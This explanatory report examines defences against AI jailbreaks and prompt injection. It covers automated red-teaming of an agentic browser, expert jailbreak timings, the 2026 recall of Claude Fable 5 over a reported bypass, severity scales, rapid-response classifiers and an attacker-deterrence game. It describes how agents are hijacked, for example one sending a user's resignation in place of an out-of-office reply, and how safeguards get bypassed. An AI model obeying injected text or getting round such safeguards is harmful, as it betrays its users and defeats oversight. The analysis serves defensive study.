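Developers can also make the model itself more resistant by training it on attacks generated by another model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this training for Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. The agent reads pages and emails, and it clicks and types for the user, so anyone who can place text where the agent will read it can attempt a prompt injection.

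OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacker proposes a piece of planted text and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to improve the text, and can repeat this several times before choosing a final version. Training rewards the attacks that work. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker learns more from each failure than they can.

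The attacker learned to lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in external reports. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and it sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks that worked and released it to all Atlas users. It also used the records of those attacks to find where to improve the safeguards around the model, such as monitoring.

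This differs from ordinary patching mainly because OpenAI's own attacker, like the attacking agent in P2Patch, then attacks the new version, so the company can discover that a fix is too narrow before anyone outside does. The search also produces many examples of each new kind of attack, which gives the agent under attack a better chance of learning what they have in common.

But each round starts from a failure that the attacker has found. If the attacker never tries a certain kind of attack, the training contains no examples of it, and the agent may be no better protected against it than before. An attacker built from the same company's models might also share some of their blind spots. OpenAI's account gives no success rates from before or after the training, so it doesn't show how much harder the agent became to fool. The company itself says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully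 'solved'".

Expert testers found jailbreaks in a later OpenAI model even after an extensive automated search. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the safety document for the models it released in July 2026, the company spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks, about as much computing as one A100 chip could do in 80 years. Yet the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing up to the launch, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of the same document. Some took only hours to find, though the testers had extensive inside access that ordinary attackers lack. The automated search may have found and removed many other jailbreaks before the experts began testing.

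### How long experts need to break a model

AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The report draws on two years of testing (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025).

The time that AISI's experts needed varied enormously. The table combines the report's main comparison with two from a talk by Xander Davies, who works on the Institute's jailbreak team (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*):

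| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | more than 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |

The experts used an already public jailbreak on the earlier model in the first row, but had to invent a new one for the later model. The roughly fortyfold difference comes from a single pair of models in one of the best-defended subjects, so it does not mean that AI models in general became forty times harder to break in six months.

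The last row may be the most informative because it has the same model on both sides, so the model's extra resistance on biology must have come from safeguards aimed at biology. AISI reached a similar conclusion by comparing models in the 2025 contest for attacking AI agents. Differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well the models resisted attacks. Companies that put more effort into their safeguards got stronger ones, but more capable models did not reliably have stronger safeguards.

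Results from 2026 are similarly mixed. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version. The six hours for cyberattacks, compared with seven for biology, does not show that safeguards got worse, because biology had been much better defended.

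*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The costs differed by a factor of more than 100. Jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attempt, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

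AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round before the launch, but it had inside access and attacked versions that OpenAI was still repairing, so its findings don't necessarily contradict the result above. Even when testers find no universal jailbreak, individual attacks can still work. Franco's automated attacks, which tried one harmful request at a time, sometimes succeeded on Fable 5.

### How much protection does a higher cost buy?

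Seven hours is very little time for a group prepared to spend months planning an attack, and only the first person has to do the search. If that person shares the jailbreak with 1,000 others, the search works out at about 25 seconds each. On these figures, even the better safeguards seem to be only a small obstacle.

However, the figures understate the difficulty for most people. AISI's testers are specialists who do this daily, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. In Anthropic's public challenge, 339 volunteers spent about 3,700 hours and found one universal jailbreak, even though a grader showed them when they were getting close. Someone without the expertise to check a model's answers may not know whether a jailbreak has worked.

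A dangerous project also needs many correct answers. The best participant in Sharma and colleagues' first bounty got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. As an illustration, the researchers supposed that an attacker had a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a project. The chance of getting detailed answers at every step would then be 0.6% for ten steps and about 0.004% for 20. Real attackers can ask again, use books or make do with partial answers, so the true chances are higher. The calculation would not hold for a universal jailbreak, which raises the chance at every step at once. This is why Anthropic worries much more about one universal jailbreak than about many narrow ones.

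Making jailbreaks take longer prevents some kinds of harm better than others. Suppose 10,000 people want forbidden answers, but only ten would spend seven hours trying to get them. If a jailbreak takes seven hours instead of ten minutes, at least 99.9% of these people are stopped, as long as nobody shares one. The harm falls by the same 99.9% if each person would have written one fraudulent email. But if any one of them could start an epidemic, the ten who remain are probably the most dangerous of the group.

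Companies have nevertheless built their strongest filters against catastrophic harms and weaker ones against many everyday harms. They have good reason to start with catastrophic harms, because any remaining gap there could do the most damage. AISI adds that a category with few honest uses may be easier to block without getting in the way of useful requests. The seven-hour figure therefore describes the best-guarded part of a model, and it is much easier to get a model to answer most other forbidden requests.

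Even a perfect filter protects only the model it is attached to. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the best models can still create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability before it becomes cheap and widely available. The buffer lasts until someone releases a similar model without working safeguards. On cyber tasks, AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

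An attacker who lacks the resources to get past the best model's safeguards can wait about six months and download a model that is nearly as good. That delay protects people from cyberattacks only if software makers use it to fix their programs, and many already have more reports of flaws than they can handle.

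## Can controlled access and fast response make up for imperfect protection?

A filter that experts can break in seven hours may still be good enough if its maker notices the break and repairs it soon afterwards. Makers who follow this strategy accept that some attacks will succeed, and try to limit how many people can attack, how long a successful attack keeps working and how much the attacker gains from it. Banks can't stop every card theft either, so they check who opens an account, watch for unusual payments and cancel a stolen card within minutes.

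In planning the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic expected its filters to keep most jailbreaks narrow and make universal ones very hard to find, and it relied on monitoring to detect and shut down any that got through. Three days after the launch, the US government forced the model off the market over a reported bypass.

### The recall of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*.

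On Thursday night, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reported that the NSA replied that it believed users could strip away the safeguards.

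On Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing both models under export controls. Anthropic needed government approval before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use them inside or outside the United States. The company had no effective way to check its users' nationality (Fortune, 2026), so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The Commerce Department had never used this provision of a 2018 export law against a commercially available AI model, according to Cyber Security News. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) analysed it, so the public knew about it mainly through Anthropic and press reports.

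David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, gave the fullest public account from the administration's side. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the order only after Amodei declined. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon had to be serious, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He denied that the order was connected to the company's earlier disputes with the government. According to an earlier Fortune (2026) report,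 the administration hoped Fable 5 could return as soon as possible once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

Other officials were harsher. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained that the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns. Several sources told the outlet that the government had warned Anthropic this launch would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the export-control order by moving to fix the flaw or pausing access, instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated. An official added that other companies' models were not national security threats because none had surpassed the level set by Mythos.

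The White House may also have issued the order because of a suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, which could help China copy the model, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this in their conversations about the jailbreak and that the company blocks access from inside China, Tom's Hardware reported.

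Anthropic disputed both the seriousness of the bypass and the claim that it had refused to act. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. A source close to the company told Axios that the government had not objected to the launch beforehand. The source said officials called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat. Anthropic warned that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, leading companies could hardly release any. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law setting out a transparent process for doing so.

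Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She thought the government's response to the report was disproportionate, because the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask.

The accounts of the refusal may conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic could have declined to withdraw the model within 90 minutes while still being willing to repair the filter. But Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source on the government's side remembered the company's first position as "no, we're not going to do anything". The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei had been hard to reach that day. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Sacks relied on conversations with people inside and outside government, and most of the others who described the calls did so anonymously.

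There is better evidence about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic later tested weaker models and found that they could reproduce what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which belongs to the department that issued the order, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. These findings support Anthropic's view of what the bypass had produced. Officials also had to consider what else the bypass might produce, since a technique that exposes minor flaws in one program could expose worse ones in another. Anthropic found no sign that the bypass unlocked abilities unique to Mythos. Press accounts of the NSA's review give its conclusion but not its evidence.

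Anthropic spent the next two weeks examining the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier. On 26 June, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models in a letter of 30 June, according to Cyber Security News (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier stops the reported technique over 99% of the time but produces more false positives in coding. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the requests that the classifier blocks.

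The shutdown was a very fast response that blocked the bypass about a day after Amazon's call, but it also blocked every other use of a model that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The repair took up to 18 days and caused some extra refusals for programmers. A maker that wants to avoid shutdowns has to repair its filters faster and agree with the government in advance on which jailbreaks are bad enough to justify a shutdown.

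### How serious is a jailbreak?

In June, AI companies and governments had no common way to describe a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and had published an early version by 3 July, when Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on it. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, for findings of no real concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors give a jailbreak points on four criteria:

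- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

The total gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for example if developers have no quick way to repair the flaw, but may not lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would now be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

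By this rule, Amazon's bypass would get a very low score if weaker models could do everything the bypass got Fable 5 to do. Officials who believed it gave access to Mythos's full abilities would have scored it much higher. So the scale would not have ended the argument in June, but it would have given both sides a question they could test by running the same requests on other models.

Measuring a jailbreak's danger against other available models may give a fair estimate of the extra harm, but it lets each company excuse its own gaps by pointing to another company's. If a poorly protected model can already help with an attack, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better protected one counts as minor. FAR.AI, for example, broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

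Adding up points can also understate how dangerous a jailbreak is. A secret, narrow jailbreak that gives experts a powerful new ability might get four points for capability gain and none for anything else, the same total as a mediocre jailbreak with one point on each criterion. Assessors can correct this by raising the level, but then the result depends on their judgement, which the scale was supposed to make more consistent.

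Anthropic plans to base its response on the score. If attackers were using a jailbreak to cause devastating damage to a power grid, for instance, it would start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also announced a team to watch its main reporting channels 24 hours a day.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes several leading AI companies, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. The system resembles CVSS, which the software industry uses to score vulnerabilities. It grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which overlap with Anthropic's criteria. The proposal is less than a month old, so its effect on how companies and governments respond to jailbreaks is not yet known.

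### Learning a whole family from one example

A fast repair achieves little if attackers can get around it with a small change. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing only one or a few of them. A language model writes imitations of an observed jailbreak that ask for other forbidden things. The developer then trains a filter on these imitations and on ordinary harmless messages, so that the filter can learn what the family has in common.

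The researchers tested this on six known kinds of attack. They gave the defence a few successful examples of each, then tested it on new attacks of the same kind and on unseen variants. The variants represented attackers who adapt an old jailbreak to a new defence. The researchers used GPT-4o and two small open models, each protected by a filter that screened the user's message before it reached the model.

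Retraining the filter worked best of the five defences compared. Retraining on one example of each kind of attack cut the success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for the variants. Of every 1,000 attacks that would have succeeded before, about four of the familiar kinds or 64 of the variants still would. Rules that matched patterns in the text also did well against familiar attacks, but their performance dropped much more against the variants than the retrained filter's did.

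Most of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers trained the filter only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests. With 1,000 attempted imitations of each kind of attack, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the imitations also helped, but less. The success rate was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest.

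Retraining barely increased how often the filter refused harmless messages. But the harmless messages used for training and testing came from the same collection, so the result would probably be worse in a new product. Peng and colleagues also chose the variants themselves, and nobody studied the retrained filter to find a way around it. They acknowledge that attackers who know about the method may learn to exploit its weaknesses.

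Anthropic later adopted the idea. When it introduced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described generating artificial jailbreaks similar to ones it had discovered and training new classifiers on them. Product repairs since then have had mixed results. The 99% figure for Fable 5's new classifier covers only the technique that Amazon reported. According to Mindgard, small changes to the prompt got past OpenAI's blocks on violent images. Neither case is a controlled test of training on imitations, but both suggest that it is much easier to stop a reported technique than a person who keeps changing it.

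Peng and colleagues also assumed that the maker can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, even if it can't do so while the model is writing it. In practice, the maker has to find the successful attack among all its traffic and update the product before many people copy the attack. The repair still comes after at least one success, so Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work better when each failure does little harm. They warn that it may be inadequate by itself when a single answer could do great harm.

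### When does an attacker give up?

A maker can spend money on finding flaws before attackers do or on repairing them faster afterwards. Majumdar and Chavan, who proved under what conditions repeated fixing can close every attack, also analysed this choice as a game. The defender moves first, then the attacker observes the defences and decides how hard to search.

The game is about a single flaw. The defender finds it at a rate of m per month, and an attacker who puts in a units of effort finds it at a rate of ra, where r is the productivity of the search. The attacker finds it first with probability ra/(ra + m) and can then use it until the defender repairs it. If the repair rate is μ per month, this takes 1/μ months on average. Each month of use is worth v to the attacker, and each unit of effort costs c, so the expected profit is:

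(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

At very low effort, the attacker's chance of being first is about ra/m, so each unit of effort brings in about vr/(mμ). Further units bring in less, so if the first unit costs at least as much as it brings in, the attacker does best not to search. This happens when mμ, the discovery rate times the repair rate, is at least vr/c.

Call this threshold θ. Below it, the attacker chooses the most profitable effort and succeeds with probability 1 − √(mμ/θ).

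Suppose a flaw is worth £4,000 a month to the attacker, and each unit of effort costs £1,000 and gives a discovery rate of one per month. The threshold is then 4,000 × 1/1,000 = 4. If the defender's discovery and repair rates are both one per month, their product is 1, a quarter of the threshold. The attacker does best with one unit of effort, which succeeds half the time. A success lasts a month on average, so the expected income is £2,000 and the expected profit is £1,000. The formula gives the same success rate, since 1 − √(1/4) = 1/2.

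| Discovery rate × repair rate, as a share of the threshold | Opportunities that end in a successful attack |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 81% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% |

A defender at a quarter of the threshold can deter the attacker by doubling both its discovery rate and its repair rate. Doubling either one alone cuts the attacker's success rate from 50% to 29%, but faster repair also shortens the time a successful attacker can use a flaw. Averaged over all opportunities, the attacker can use a flaw for about 4 days instead of 15 if the defender doubles the repair rate, and for about 9 days if it doubles the discovery rate.

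Better testing can make the attacker search harder, up to a point. In the example, the attacker's effort rises with the defender's discovery rate up to one discovery per month, then falls as the rate increases further. The attacker's chance of success falls throughout, so more attempted attacks don't necessarily mean that the defence is getting worse.

Faster repair is especially useful when attacks are cheap. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, attacks cost so little that the defender should spend all its extra money on repair. Compared with a plan that can improve only discovery, this cuts the average time of use by 62% and the defender's total cost, including losses from attacks, by 38%. The best plan may still let some attacks succeed, because complete deterrence can cost more than the losses it prevents.

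Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real attacks. They also assume that a success is worth more the longer it lasts. That fits someone who uses a jailbreak to write fraudulent emails every day, but not someone who needs one dangerous answer. If a success is worth a fixed amount V however soon the maker repairs the flaw, the repair rate drops out of the calculation. Fast repair then does not deter the attacker, who gives up only when m is at least Vr/c.

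Sharing jailbreaks also weakens deterrence, because someone who copies a published one spends almost no effort finding it. This puts c close to zero and makes the threshold extremely high.

### Giving trusted users more access

A maker can apply different safeguards to different people. Fable 5's cybersecurity filters are meant to block clearly dangerous requests, such as making ransomware, and to allow clearly useful ones, such as debugging. Much security work lies between the two. For example, companies hire testers to break into their networks, and these testers use many of the same methods as criminals. Anthropic expects to block requests for this kind of work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

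Vetting helps by lowering the share of attackers among the people who ask. Suppose an answer is worth £100 to an honest tester but does £1 million of damage if it goes to an attacker. If one requester in 1,000 is an attacker, the expected damage is £1,000 per answer, and the maker should refuse. If vetting reduces this to one in 100,000, the expected damage is £10, and the maker should answer.

In October, Anthropic was expanding a programme that lets vetted cybersecurity professionals test its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

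Each approved organisation also gives attackers another way in. In April, outsiders reached the restricted Mythos model using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware. If each of 200 approved organisations had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one such incident each year would be 87%. The maker therefore has to monitor trusted users too, and be able to cut off one without shutting out the rest. Anthropic had already done this in a case involving a global telecoms company, a source close to Anthropic told Axios.

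Identity checks can make such controls more precise. An order about foreign nationals also stopped Americans from using the models, because Anthropic could not check nationality. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring developers who wanted some of its most advanced models to show a government-issued ID. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

Honest defenders may lose time while they wait for approval. Moussouris argued that defence will not keep up with attackers unless all AI models help defenders as Fable 5 had helped Amazon's researchers. A defender who waits two months for approval loses 29% to 50% of the four to seven months before open-weight models catch up on cyber tasks. The June shutdown also took Mythos away from the Glasswing partners who were using it to find flaws in software.

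The harm that vetting prevents is hard to measure because nobody can observe what rejected applicants would have done with the model. A maker could at least publish how long applicants wait, how many it rejects and how often approved users misuse their access.

### Keeping records and banning accounts

A maker has to notice an attack before it can stop it. Investigators can detect some misuse only by comparing many conversations, or by searching for earlier uses of a newly reported jailbreak. Anthropic therefore required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, and acknowledged that the policy caused real problems with customers.

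If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, the system's maker has to store the conversations of the other 9,999 to investigate that one. Stored conversations can leak, and courts can demand them. A hospital or law firm may also have promised its own clients that nobody else will keep their information.

According to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026), in September Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This meets part of the privacy objection, because software can check a conversation without the company storing it. But investigators can't go back to conversations that have been deleted. An automated monitor detects only what it is designed to detect, so it may miss a new jailbreak until someone reports it, and by then the evidence of earlier uses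 is gone.

A banned attacker can open another account, so a ban mainly raises c, the cost of searching in the game. If a jailbreak takes 2,000 attempts to find and the maker bans each account after 20 suspicious ones, the attacker needs 100 accounts. At £1 each, these add £100 to the cost of the attack, which will deter almost nobody. If each account needs a new identity document that costs £200, they add £20,000. Bans therefore work much better with identity checks, although attackers may respond by stealing honest users' accounts.

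Anthropic's *Security* notes that the company reported in September that it had identified and disrupted malicious operations over the previous eight months. Such case studies show that monitoring catches some attackers. To measure the effect of monitoring, a company would also have to estimate how many attackers it misses and how many return under new names.

### Paying people to report jailbreaks

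Bounties help defenders find jailbreaks faster by giving outsiders a reason to report them instead of using or selling them. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading AI companies with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic added a reporting programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks when Fable 5 returned.

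Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models before release for many of the companies that develop them. Even so, the companies often dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables for updating safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. A bounty does little good if the company learns of a flaw sooner but leaves it open.

Automated searches may take over some of this work. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters that would at least match the combined abilities of its hundreds of bounty participants. It declared the goal complete on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company assessed the new system using bounties that ran against its biological weapons filters between April and September.

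An automated system can attack each new filter as soon as the filter is ready, whereas a bounty may take weeks to produce results. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and a system can match a crowd's total while missing some of the jailbreaks the crowd found. Maillart and colleagues found that individual researchers run out of bugs they can find, which is a good reason to keep inviting new people. Attackers may also build automated systems, which would make their searches more productive and make them harder to deter.

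### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't control the copies people have downloaded, so it can't ban their users, monitor their conversations or make anyone install a better filter. A government can order the developer to stop distributing the model, but existing copies will still work.

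In Majumdar and Chavan's game, the repair rate is close to zero for an attacker who has a copy of the released weights. The product of the two rates is therefore close to zero, and the chance of a successful attack approaches 100%. The developer can release an improved version, which may protect honest users from prompt injection, but an attacker will keep the old one. Protection against misuse therefore has to be in place before release. The developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, or decide not to release the weights.

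FAR.AI launched its leaderboard with a proposed minimum standard for safeguards, consisting entirely of defences that some developers already use. If other companies adopted the standard, attackers would find fewer easy alternatives to well-protected models. The standard could not restore control over open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Society can still reduce what an attacker gains from those models. If software makers have fixed the flaws that a downloaded model can find, and users have installed the fixes, the model is much less useful for breaking into their computers. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they request, so someone who has obtained dangerous instructions still has trouble getting the materials.
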